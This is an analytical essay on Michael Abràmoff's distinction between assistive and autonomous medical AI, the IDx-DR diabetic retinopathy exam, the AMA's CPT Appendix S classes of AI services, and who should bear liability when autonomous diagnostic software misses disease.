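# Michael Abràmoff and the assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes of medical AI in the AMA's CPT code set

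## What Abràmoff means by autonomous and assistive AI

Michael D. Abràmoff is a retina specialist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa, where he holds a chair in ophthalmology and appointments in engineering. He divides medical AI into assistive AI, which helps a clinician reach a medical decision, and autonomous AI, which makes the decision itself. He argues that liability and payment should depend on which kind is used. He is best known for IDx-DR, an autonomous system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in any field of medicine.

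He has a financial interest in the outcome of that argument. In 2010 he founded IDx, now Digital Diagnostics, which makes the device, now called LumineticsCore. In the disclosure at the front of a slide deck, *The Bidirectional Relationship between AI and Neuroscience*, he lists himself as the company's founder, investor, director and consultant, and also lists patents. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) warns that his position as an AI creator, his term for a company or person that develops such systems, may bias him towards payment for AI.

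### One patient, one exam

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It often causes no symptoms until sight is permanently lost, so guidelines call for regular eye exams, traditionally by a specialist, but many patients never have one. Abràmoff told Delmendo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, that only 15% of insured patients aged 10 to 64 completed a yearly exam in one large study; other estimates are as high as nearly half. As a young ophthalmologist, he spent much of his time examining diabetic patients with healthy eyes, while those with severe disease arrived too late.

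Suppose a woman with diabetes and no known eye disease visits her primary care clinic. A staff member seats her at a retinal camera and takes two pictures of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The staff member needs about four hours of training to do this. Software checks the pictures for focus, exposure and field of view within seconds. If the pictures fail this check three times, the staff member widens her pupils with drops and can try three more times.

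Once the pictures pass, a second algorithm runs. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, pick out the lesions an ophthalmologist would look for, such as hemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) words the two possible results as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months."

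The exam takes 5 to 15 minutes, so the patient's doctor can discuss the result with her before she leaves. If it is positive, she goes to an eye specialist, who examines her again and decides on treatment. If it is negative, she goes home without a specialist having seen the pictures. The two possible errors therefore have quite different consequences, because the specialist will catch a false positive but no one is assigned to check a negative result.

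Physicians still have a role. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, restricts the device to prescription use and states that physicians should review its results and advise patients on referral. The FDA also requires a warning that this type of device gives "a screening diagnosis only".

### The trial behind the authorization

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. IDx paid for the study, but an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final. After the clinic's operator finished with a participant, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin then graded the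 photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output.

Both methods gave a usable result for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The investigators had recruited extra high-risk patients partway through, and after a statistical adjustment they reported a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients flagged) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of the others cleared) of 90.7%, above their targets of 85% and 82.5%. The formal test used lower thresholds of 75% and 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial is stronger evidence that sensitivity is well above 75% than that it is above 85%. The software flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage.

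When Abràmoff writes that a computer makes "the medical decision", he means a narrow one, whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. The designers built the software to detect only diabetic eye disease, so it gave a negative result for six of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

The FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market. IDx-DR now has a rival, AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

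### From authorization to payment

FDA authorization lets a company sell a device for a stated use, but it does not oblige insurers to pay when a clinic uses the device. The clinic normally needs a billing code to be paid by an insurer. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main physicians' organization in the United States, maintains a set of billing codes called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Each code identifies a service. The clinic puts the code on its claim, and the insurer uses it to work out what it owes.

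The CPT Editorial Panel, a body within the AMA, adds, revises and deletes codes. Category I codes are for established services that many clinicians already perform and that published evidence supports. Any device involved has the FDA authorization it needs. Category III codes are temporary codes for emerging services. They let insurers and researchers track how often clinicians use a new service, but they usually have no national price.

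The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, decides what Medicare pays. A separate AMA committee advises it on the physician work and expenses that each service involves. Private insurers set their own rates, often as a percentage of Medicare's.

IDx-DR passed through each of these stages. The Panel created a Category I code for the exam, CPT 92229, in May 2019, and CMS set national payment values for it from January 2022. The Panel has also adopted an official classification of AI services, with an "augmentative" class between assistive and autonomous, the only two classes in Abràmoff's scheme.

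### Who makes the decision?

Abràmoff distinguishes autonomous from assistive AI by whether the computer or the clinician makes the medical decision. His slide "Autonomous vs Assistive AI", which appears in the neuroscience deck and in a 2023 deck, *The Intersection of Health and Innovation*, lists four differences between them. It cites a 2021 paper that he wrote with FDA staff and others.

| | Assistive AI | Autonomous AI |
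|---|---|---|
| Medical decision | By the clinician | By the "computer" |
| Liability | With the clinician | With the AI creator |
| Place in the workflow | Patient is already in care | Immediate, at the point of care; a clinic can add it wherever the patient is |
| Real-world value | Better outcomes for existing patients | Better outcomes for patients and populations, including less health inequity |

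Only the first row is a definition. The liability row is a claim about who should answer for mistakes, which has to be argued separately. The other two rows look like generalizations from IDx-DR, and neither is always true. A company could put assistive software in a primary care clinic to help a family doctor read retinal photographs, and Abràmoff has tested autonomous AI in a specialist eye clinic, on patients already there to see the specialist. Autonomy makes it possible to offer the exam where there is no specialist, but whether the AI reaches people who would otherwise go without the exam depends on where clinics install it.

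Abràmoff's wording for autonomous AI has changed over the years. About a month after the authorization, in Digital Diagnostics' *Interview with Dr. Michael Abramoff, President of IDx*, he described it as AI that makes a clinical or therapeutic decision by itself. The trial paper of the same year describes it more practically, as a use that "removes the requirement for review by human experts". *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020), adds a condition about liability, so that the system decides without human oversight and its creator "assumes medical liability". The 2022 reimbursement paper omits that condition and describes autonomous AI as AI that "makes a clinical decision without human oversight".

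The 2020 definition makes liability part of what "autonomous" means. The claim that the creator of autonomous AI is liable is then true by definition, which gives a skeptic no reason to accept it. A product that diagnosed patients by itself, but whose maker disclaimed liability, would also be neither autonomous nor assistive. Defining the terms only by who or what makes the decision avoids both problems, so it is the better standard for judging Abràmoff's claims.

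The phrase "without human oversight" also needs qualifying, because the FDA expects a physician to review the result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 article, takes "autonomous" to mean that no physician reviews the images at the point of care, and describes the system's job as screening rather than final diagnosis, whereas Abràmoff calls the output a diagnosis. His most accurate description may be the one he gave Robeznieks in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, an AMA news article, where he said that primary care doctors are in effect outsourcing the decision in the eye exam to the AI. They keep responsibility for the patient's diabetes but hand over one judgment that many of them would not feel comfortable making.

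### The productivity claim

Abràmoff built autonomous AI to address what he called a "productivity gap" in a profile by the University of Iowa (2022): other industries have automated, while physicians still do most diagnostic work by hand. He traces rising costs and unequal access to this gap. In the 2018 interview, he concluded that AI "needs to be autonomous" to make physicians more productive. If a specialist still has to look at every patient, software can shorten each look, but the specialist's hours still limit how many patients are served. With autonomous AI, some patients don't need the specialist to look at them at all.

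*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this in an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had three specialists and far more patients than it could see. The trial randomized 105 clinic days. Eligible diabetic patients had the AI exam on every day, but the clinic acted on the result on only 51 of them, when patients with a negative result could finish their visit without seeing a specialist. On those days the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour, against 1.14 on the other days, a gain of 40%. The software alone completed 331 visits, and other patients took the freed places.

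This is good evidence that autonomous AI can raise productivity in an overloaded clinic. Because the control days used no AI diagnosis, it is not evidence that *only* autonomous AI can do so. Testing that claim fairly would require a third group in which specialists used assistive software.

Other research counts against the strong version of this claim. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, includes a randomized trial with 238 physicians in which one AI note-taking tool cut documentation time by 9.5%. Such tools leave the medical decisions to the physician. Physicians could use the time saved to see more patients, though they may not. A weaker claim is probably still defensible, that autonomous AI could increase the number of patients seen by more than assistive AI could.

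Abràmoff's position seems to have softened too. In an undated interview with Digital Diagnostics, he said he had not seen assistive AI "moving the needle" on the core problems of healthcare. The company's summary of a Winter 2024 interview, *The Past, Present and Future of Autonomous AI*, describes both assistive and autonomous AI as valuable, with autonomous AI better at expanding access.

### Trying the test on three cases

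*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Abràmoff, gives two examples from radiology. In the first, software shows a radiologist the probability that a chest X-ray contains an abnormality. The radiologist reads the film and writes the report, so the software is assistive. It remains assistive even if the radiologist nearly always follows the software's estimate, because the classification depends on who makes the decision, not on how much the software influences it.

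Their second example is software that identifies normal chest X-rays and reports them by itself, which a product called ChestLink has European approval to do. The software is autonomous for the films it reports, because no radiologist makes the decision. The remaining films go to a radiologist. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a 2024 article on European data protection law, has a middle class for systems like this, which take the medical decision but ask for human input in certain instances. Abràmoff has no middle class, but he does not need one if he applies the test to each decision rather than to the whole product. His own device also has to be assessed decision by decision. It gave no diagnosis for about 4% of trial participants because their pictures were too poor, and his 2023 deck labels the component that checks image quality "assistive AI".

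The third case, software that only reorders a radiologist's reading queue to put suspected emergencies first, is harder to classify. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, which suggests that the software is assistive. In the reimbursement paper, Abràmoff and his co-authors give that label to a similar product, the stroke-detection software Viz LVO. But the queue software sets the order alone, which would make it autonomous if a place in the queue counts as a medical decision. Abràmoff's definitions do not settle whether it does. His examples are nearly all diagnoses, so by his usage the software is most likely assistive. However, when one radiologist has a long list of scans, a patient whose bleed the software fails to detect will wait behind others because of a ranking that no clinician made.

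## The three classes in CPT Appendix S and Abràmoff's part in them

Appendix S of the CPT code set is the official classification of medical AI. Its augmentative class, which Abràmoff's scheme lacks, is for software that calculates a clinically useful measure, such as a score, without interpreting it. Companies and medical societies consult the appendix when they apply to the CPT Editorial Panel for a new code, because it guides the wording of the code's description.

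### The workgroup

The AMA designed CPT codes to describe the work of physicians. The value of that work depends on the time, skill and mental effort it takes, and on the stress of a possible risk to the patient. These measures are hard to apply to software. In 2020 the AMA's Digital Medicine Payment Advisory Group, a body of outside advisers, formed a workgroup on AI to look for gaps in the codes, propose a framework and consider routes to payment. *Understanding the AI Taxonomy* (Prestesater, Frank and Ashley, 2022) explains that the workgroup listed the AI products it expected by 2025 and considered what language their codes would need.

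The Panel accepted the workgroup's taxonomy at the meeting that began on September 30, 2021. The AMA's *CPT® Editorial Summary of Panel Actions September-October 2021* (2021) lists January 2023 as the effective date, but the AMA moved the date up. According to DecisionHealth, the AMA released the text on December 30, 2021, effective January 1, 2022, with the printed version to follow in the 2023 manual.

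Abràmoff was a member of the workgroup, and Richard Frank, then chief medical officer of the device maker Siemens Healthineers, co-chaired it. The AMA's *Digital Medicine Payment Advisory Group* page lists Abràmoff as a member of a subgroup on payment for AI, not of the full advisory group. He is the fourth of ten authors of the workgroup's account, *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022). They write that "the workgroup selected these terms" and do not credit any one member. Abràmoff had been calling his device autonomous since 2018, so he may well have brought that word to the workgroup, but this is a guess. Other members also had commercial interests, since the authors' affiliations include Philips and the insurer Aetna as well as Digital Diagnostics.

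### From "automated" to "autonomous"

The code for the retinal exam, CPT 92229, is older than the appendix. The American Academy of Ophthalmology applied for it with the support of Abràmoff's company, and the Panel described the service as "automated". In Digital Diagnostics' announcement, *New CPT code for Automated Point-of-care Retinal Imaging* (2019), Abràmoff was already calling it a milestone for "autonomous AI". The Panel had no precedent for the word "autonomous". Automation distinguishes 92229 from the two codes before it, which cover the same kind of imaging read by people. In Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline*, 92227 is for remote review by clinical staff and 92228 is for remote interpretation by a physician or other qualified professional.

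The workgroup disliked "automated" because it suggests that a machine is merely making a job more efficient. The word also raised a billing problem, because insurers pay for services that a patient needs, and if software runs automatically on everyone, perhaps nobody has judged that this patient needed it. Frank and colleagues give the example of an image archive that computes three-dimensional volumes for every chest CT scan, though the measurement has proven useful for only some of those patients.

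In February 2022 the Panel replaced "automated" with "autonomous" in code 92229, effective January 2023, according to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Summary of Panel Actions February 2022* (2022). At the same meeting it accepted two temporary codes for "autonomous" software that calculates and adjusts insulin doses, though the application was still titled "Automated Insulin Titration". The new word makes it clearer that the software's report takes the place of a physician's interpretation. It does not solve the billing problem by itself, since a clinic could run autonomous software on everyone too.

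### The classes and levels

The Panel accepted a revision of the appendix in May 2026. The revision takes effect in January 2027, according to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Summary of Panel Actions May 2026* (2026) and its *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, so the earlier text applies through the end of 2026. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* contains the revised definitions.

Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data. It does not derive parameters (quantitative or categorical outputs such as an index, score or classification) or draw conclusions. A physician or other qualified professional must interpret the output and write the report. The workgroup's original example was computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on an image so that the radiologist does not overlook them.

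Augmentative software derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input, so adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. The Panel's example is fractional flow reserve, the blood pressure beyond a narrowing in a heart artery as a fraction of the pressure before it. Cardiologists can measure it by threading a wire into the artery, but software can estimate it from a CT scan. The number helps a cardiologist decide whether to treat the narrowing, but the software does not make that decision. Applicants must document that the output is "clinically meaningful", meaning that it contributes to managing the patient. If doctors already use an equivalent measure, the new one should match it. If the measure is novel, studies should validate its impact on how doctors manage patients.

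Autonomous software derives parameters and then interprets them, without a physician taking part at the time. It must arrive at a definitive diagnosis or recommend specific management, and it may go on to start that management itself. The retinal exam is the Panel's example. The class has three levels, which are easiest to tell apart with an imaginary insulin program:

- **Level I:** The program recommends a new dose, and nothing changes until a physician accepts the recommendation.
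- **Level II:** The program is about to change the dose, and it alerts the physician, who has a reasonable opportunity to cancel the change first.
- **Level III:** The program changes the dose and keeps adjusting it unless a physician intervenes. The physician must still review, usually over several adjustments, whether the treatment is meeting its goals.

### Why "AI" has no definition

The appendix is a taxonomy of AI that deliberately leaves "AI" undefined, because the Panel considers the term neither sufficient nor necessary to describe the clinical use of any product. Frank told Robeznieks in an interview, in *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI*, that what is new is the machine doing work on the physician's behalf. A code identifies a service to a patient, so two programs with the same output and clinical role belong in the same class, even if one is a neural network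 and the other follows rules written by experts. The workgroup wanted to include such rule-based "expert systems". Its first example of augmentative software, magnetic resonance spectroscopy, was one of them and makes data about tissue chemistry understandable.

This is a sensible way to sort services, but it doesn't settle which services should be sorted. The AMA tells applicants to consult the appendix if their service is "AI-enabled". In *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), health policy blogger Bruce Quinn imagines an applicant who thinks a service is not AI facing a Panel whose members disagree about whether it is. The post, published on Discoveries in Health Policy, consists mostly of critiques by two chatbots, labeled as such.

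An earlier post, Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA CPT Wrestles with Digital Pathology & AI Genomics* (2026), points to something close to a definition in the application form's section on "identifying software as AI". The question there is whether the software has done more than "data processing", such as organizing, transmitting or visually enhancing data. If the Panel applies that question consistently, it settles Quinn's imaginary dispute, though applicants have to look outside the appendix to find it.

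### What the Panel changed in 2026

The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the code set had one AI code in 2021 and that the Panel has now accepted 43, including some for the 2028 code year. The count measures how many services have codes, not how often clinics use them. Most AI services enter the code set under temporary Category III codes. The article also acknowledges that applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the classes apart, particularly assistive and augmentative. The Panel's Digital Medicine Coding Committee, which Frank co-chairs, proposed the revision after several months of discussion with companies, insurers, medical societies and federal agencies.

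The earlier wording in this comparison comes from the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), except for the older meaning of "clinically meaningful", which is from Frank and colleagues.

| | Earlier text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the class | The work the machine performs for the physician | The software's output and its role in care |
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysis or conclusions | Supplies relevant data without a derived parameter or conclusions |
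| Augmentative | Analyzes or quantifies data; a physician must interpret the output | Derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input; a physician's interpretation is "conditional" |
| Autonomous, Level III | A physician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest the action | A physician must oversee the software and review its performance |
| "Clinically meaningful" | A prudent physician would judge the output directly useful in the patient's care | Documents show that the output contributes to the patient's management |
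| "Likelihood of" | Example of an autonomous conclusion | Typical wording of an assistive output |

The change from "machine" to "software output" lets an applicant point to what appears in the report instead of arguing about what happens inside the program. Under the earlier text, assistive software did not "analyze" data, but any program that finds a suspicious spot on an image almost certainly does. The new test of clinical meaning is also stricter, because it requires documents, whereas a physician's opinion might have been enough before.

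For augmentative services, "conditional" reflects the Panel's view that existing codes usually cover the physician's work. For example, when a surgeon uses a software-derived score to plan an operation, that work is part of the planning.

The meaning of the phrase "likelihood of" changed the most. In 2022, a computer's statement about the likelihood of disease could be an autonomous conclusion if it served to establish a diagnosis. In the revision, the phrase indicates that a physician still has to interpret the output. The earlier version was arguably already inconsistent, since by 2025 the Panel's example of assistive software was a program that assesses a patient's risk of heart disease.

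### Risk and risk scores

That program is still the assistive example in the AMA's revised table, but by the revised definitions it looks augmentative. It analyzes an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and assesses the risk that the heart is not working properly. The revised text treats "risk for" as assistive wording but "risk scores" as augmentative outputs. If the program reports a percentage, or only "high" or "low", its output is quantitative or categorical, which is how the Panel defines a derived parameter. A risk of heart disease is also plainly different in kind from an electrical trace.

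One of the chatbot critiques in Discoveries in Health Policy makes much the same objection, and adds that the software's class may come to depend on how a company words its report. Companies have a motive to choose those words carefully, because augmentative software, unlike assistive software, needs evidence of clinical meaning.

A risk score without evidence of clinical meaning fits neither the assistive nor the augmentative class. The revised text makes the augmentative label depend on such evidence, so the Panel could argue with some basis that a risk estimate remains assistive until someone shows that it contributes to patient management. But the definition of assistive software excludes *any* derived parameter, proven or not.

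Simple arithmetic causes a similar problem. Doctors estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, by adding points for age, high blood pressure and other factors. A program that adds up the points is neither assistive, because it produces a score, nor augmentative, because it only adds. The Panel may want to exclude such calculators from the taxonomy, in which case a sentence saying so would help.

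The January post also includes a chatbot essay arguing that the AMA designed its AI policies around radiology and that they suit laboratory medicine badly. In genetic testing, software commonly turns sequenced DNA into a list of mutations without a pathologist's judgment, and laboratories worked this way long before anyone called it autonomous AI. The essay's similar complaint about pathology slides is weaker as a criticism of the classes, because slide-reading software can fit one of them, whatever insurers decide to pay for it. In May 2026 the Panel accepted three temporary codes for augmentative analysis of tissue from pancreatic, breast and prostate cancers.

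### The level of the retinal exam

The boundary between augmentative and autonomous software is uncertain too. The Panel lists categorical classifications among augmentative outputs, and "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected" is one. The retinal exam is classed as autonomous because the software adds advice to refer the patient and no physician has to interpret the pictures. The second chatbot critique concludes that the Panel is sorting by both the kind of output and the physician's role, which usually go together but don't have to. Its best example is a simple alarm that changes a treatment when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The alarm derives no parameter, like assistive software, but it acts without a physician, like autonomous software at Level III.

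The revised table puts the retinal exam at Level I. This fits a positive result well, because the software recommends a referral and a clinician has to arrange it or decide against it. It fits a negative result less well, because "Rescreen in 12 months" requires no action that day. The advice takes effect unless a physician objects, which is closer to how Level III works. The levels depend on what action the software initiates, and even an incorrect negative result initiates none.

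Level I is still the best fit of the three levels, because Level III is for software that itself starts managing the patient. But the physician's power to reject the recommendation is weaker than the definition implies. A family doctor might overrule a negative result because the patient complains of blurred vision, but few family doctors could find a mistake in the software's reading of the photographs.

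### Who decides, or what comes out

Abràmoff classifies software by who makes the medical decision, while the Panel looks mainly at what the software produces. The results are easy to reconcile on the standard examples. A radiologist decides how to interpret the marks from computer-aided detection, and a cardiologist decides what to do about a low flow reserve, so both are assistive by Abràmoff's test. The retinal exam is autonomous by either test. The Panel mostly divides Abràmoff's assistive class into assistive and augmentative, according to whether the clinician receives data or a validated measure. That distinction affects what evidence the applicant needs and what the physician can bill for.

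The two schemes also treat oversight differently. Abràmoff writes "without human oversight", but Frank told a 2025 code-set symposium that autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician", according to Robeznieks in *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*. Taken literally, Abràmoff's phrase would exclude everything at Level III, where the revision now requires oversight. The two positions are mostly compatible if he means that no one checks each decision before it takes effect and the Panel means that a physician reviews the results over time.

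A harder conflict arises when software reaches a diagnosis and a capable physician reconsiders it. For example, a program might examine a photograph of a mole, report a probable melanoma and recommend a biopsy, which a dermatologist accepts or rejects after looking at the mole. The program has produced a diagnosis and a specific recommendation that needs a physician's judgment, which matches the Panel's description of Level I. By Abràmoff's test, however, it is assistive, because the dermatologist decides. If a family doctor who cannot tell a melanoma from a harmless mole used the same program and simply followed its advice, the CPT class should stay the same because the output is identical, but in practice the program would be making the decision. Abràmoff's argument about liability depends on who decides, so a court applying it could not determine who is liable from the program's CPT class.

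## The argument that the creator of autonomous AI should bear liability

Abràmoff argues that when autonomous AI misses a disease, the company that created it should be liable, not the doctor who ordered the exam. He put the case briefly at an AMA meeting in 2020, which Robeznieks covered in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*. A doctor is liable for a diagnosis, he said, so if a creator claims that its AI does what a specialist does, "you have to assume liability". He has not set the argument out in formal steps, but his statements and an AMA policy he endorses amount to this:

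1. With autonomous AI, the computer makes the medical decision.
2. Liability for a medical decision should fall on the party that makes it and can best prevent errors.
3. The creator is that party, because it designed and tested the software. It can also insure itself against mistakes.
4. So the creator should be liable when the AI misdiagnoses a patient.

Abràmoff holds that the clinician should be liable when AI is assistive. According to the systematic review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, his reason is that the clinician can evaluate the software's output independently. He limits the creator's liability to harm that occurs when a clinic uses the device properly and for its labeled purpose, and the clinic remains responsible for proper use.

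### The AMA's 2019 policy

The AMA adopted a policy on liability for medical AI at its 2019 annual meeting, which Tyroch (2026) reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution proposed to an AMA section. The policy's general principle is that liability should give an incentive to prevent harm to the party that best knows a system's risks and can best prevent that harm. For autonomous AI used in screening, diagnosis or treatment, that party is the developer, who "must accept this liability" by carrying insurance and through its agreements with users.

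This policy calls for creators of autonomous AI to assume liability, but Abràmoff and colleagues overstate it in their 2022 reimbursement paper when they write that it "requires" this. The word "must" appears in a list of things for which the AMA "will further advocate", so it is a demand addressed to lawmakers and companies. The AMA is a private association and cannot make a company compensate an injured patient. In 2019, MedTech Dive reported the policy as a position the AMA would advocate while other authorities were still debating the question. In its November 2024 report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the AMA expected courts to mostly determine liability.

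The AMA also has a stake in the argument, since it represents physicians and developer liability would relieve them of liability. Under a later policy in Tyroch's reprint, physicians should not be liable for the performance of *any* AI technology unless they knew, or had reason to know, of concerns about its quality and safety. This goes further than Abràmoff does, because it would also protect many users of assistive AI.

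### Abràmoff's influence and his company's practice

Abràmoff told Robeznieks that his company took this position early on and that it is now AMA policy. In Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, he describes developer liability as something "we have been advocating for and practicing for years". These statements are good evidence that he agreed with the AMA and campaigned for the same position, but not that he helped write the policy. His membership in the CPT workgroup can't explain the policy, because the AMA formed that group a year later.

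The trade publication Imaging Technology News reported that IDx had bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients. Abràmoff's 2023 slide deck lists "Medical liability with the creator" among the features of the device, which suggests that the creator's liability is partly a selling point. A family doctor may be more willing to use software that reads retinas if its creator is liable for its mistakes.

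But insurance pays only what the company owes, which depends on the law and on its contracts with clinics. The company's announcement includes no contract terms. Patients often sue everyone involved, so a clinic would want to know whether the company must also pay the clinic's legal costs and damages, and up to what amount.

### A missed case of retinopathy

Suppose the woman in the primary care clinic does have more than mild retinopathy. The photographs are good, but the software misses the disease. No specialist examines her for a year, and she loses part of her sight.

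In an assistive version of the exam, the software marks suspicious spots and a clinician reads the pictures. Suppose the software misses lesions and the clinician agrees that the eyes look healthy. By Abràmoff's rule the clinician is liable. This seems fair if the clinician is an eye specialist, who could have seen the lesions without the software. If she is a family doctor with no training in retinal photographs, the rule still makes her liable, but his reason for it, that she can evaluate the output independently, no longer applies. The better criticism of her, or of the clinic, is that she should not have been reading the pictures.

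The real exam is autonomous at Level I. The software reports a negative result and advises another exam in 12 months, and the doctor passes this on. Abràmoff would hold the creator liable in this case. The doctor still has to consider what she knows about the patient beyond the images. If the patient complained of blurred vision and the doctor sent her home anyway, the doctor's negligence contributed to the harm.

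No retinal exam is classed at Level III, but a program at that level could run the whole screening process, scheduling each exam and making referrals unless a physician intervenes. Abràmoff told Robeznieks, in *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, that an abnormal result can already generate an automatic appointment with a specialist. The creator would be liable for a missed case for the same reason as at Level I. However, Level III requires a physician to oversee the software and review its performance, so the physician would have less to do with each case but more responsibility for the program's record. If local specialists kept finding advanced disease in patients the program had cleared, and nobody at the clinic looked into it, the clinic would share the blame.

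Not every missed case comes from a wrong reading of good photographs. Applying Abràmoff's limits to other failures gives roughly these answers:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The software misread good photographs | The creator |
| The software accepted photographs too poor to read | Mostly the creator, whose software checks their quality |
| The software rejected the photographs, and nobody arranged another exam | The clinic |
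| The clinic tested someone outside the label, such as a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy | The clinic, unless the company encouraged this use |
| The software correctly advised a referral, and nobody followed it up | The clinic, or the supplier of an automatic booking system that failed |

The first row raises the hardest problem. In the 2018 trial, the software missed 25 of the 198 participants who had more than mild disease. A device that works as its label describes will therefore miss about one such patient in eight. Under malpractice law, doctors are liable for a missed diagnosis only if they were negligent. If the same standard applies to creators, a patient may have no one to sue successfully when a well-tested device misses their disease. If creators must pay for every miss, they face a stricter standard than the specialists whose work the software does.

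Abràmoff's comparison with a doctor supports the negligence standard. The AMA's wording, liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis", could support the stricter one. The argument covers who should be liable but not for which mistakes, and this is its largest gap.

### Testing the premises

The premise that the computer makes the decision is the easiest to defend. It is true if "the medical decision" means only the reading of the photographs.

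The second premise combines two tests, who decides and who can best prevent errors, which sometimes identify different parties. The first test alone doesn't make the creator liable, because the decision-maker is a computer, which can't be sued. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, discusses making AI a legal person that could be sued, but opposes it, partly because the people behind the system could then escape responsibility. So a person or organization has to be liable in the software's place, and it need not be the creator. Iong describes another theory, under which a hospital can't delegate its duty to provide safe care to a machine, so it answers for its AI much as it answers for its staff. Abràmoff's own description of the exam as outsourcing fits this theory rather well, since a business that outsources part of its work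 often remains responsible to its customers.

If liability should follow the ability to prevent errors, the creator of autonomous AI should bear it. The company chose the training images and the threshold for a positive result, and it can correct every copy of the software at once. A single clinic would see too few missed cases to notice a pattern. But much of this is also true of assistive software. A radiologist may catch a nodule that the software overlooked, yet have no way of knowing that the software performs badly on images from one brand of scanner. By the same test, creators of assistive AI should answer for hidden flaws like this one. Abràmoff's reasoning therefore supports a less sharp division than the one on his slide.

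The point about insurance is weaker. Doctors and hospitals carry insurance too, so it is not a reason to hold the creator liable in particular. A software error can also be repeated across thousands of exams. At the 2020 meeting, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then chair of the AMA's board, warned that badly validated algorithms could harm millions before anybody noticed. Claims from a repeated error could exceed a small company's insurance, and patients might then recover more from a hospital.

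### What physicians and creators risk

The 2023 paper by Saenz and colleagues, which Abràmoff co-wrote, is more cautious than his slide. It uses eight malpractice scenarios that legal scholars built from three yes-or-no questions: whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is correct, and whether the physician follows it. The scholars thought the physician might be liable in only two scenarios, one in which the physician ignores a correct recommendation of standard care and one in which the physician follows an incorrect recommendation of nonstandard care. In both, the patient is harmed after the physician departs from accepted practice, which is the main basis for malpractice liability.

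Saenz and colleagues think the second scenario is less dangerous than it looks, because mock jurors often decided that the physician should not be liable. They conclude that following rigorously validated AI should reduce a physician's risk. The mock jurors' decisions are weak evidence for this, because the jurors judged short written cases and most real disputes end before a jury verdict. Saenz and colleagues acknowledge that only lawsuits will bring real clarity.

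The missed case of retinopathy does not clearly fit any one scenario. It seems better to treat relying on the negative result as standard care, because the doctor did not know that the patient had the disease and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care have supported the autonomous exam since 2020. The legal test is whether a doctor acted reasonably given what was known at the time. If the patient's actual condition counted instead, the doctor would be in the second risky scenario, because waiting a year is not standard care for someone with more than mild disease.

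The paper describes two main risks for creators. A patient could sue for negligence, for example if the company tested its software on the same data it used for training. A clinic or hospital could sue for breach of contract if the software did not perform as promised. It says creators can reduce these risks by buying insurance and by negotiating a cap on their total liability to the hospital, or an indemnity, which is a promise by the hospital to cover the creator's losses when the hospital or its staff caused the harm.

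An indemnity of that kind is consistent with Abràmoff's position, because he holds clinics responsible for their own mistakes. A cap on the creator's payments is inconsistent with it, because the hospital has to bear any cost of the creator's error above the cap. A company could therefore say publicly that it accepts liability while its contracts leave much of the loss with its customers.

### Approval without real review

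Abràmoff's division also gives companies a motive to keep a clinician nominally in charge. If a company sells its software as assistive and a clinician has to click "approve" on each result, the clinician bears the liability as the decision-maker, even if she has no time to check the results.

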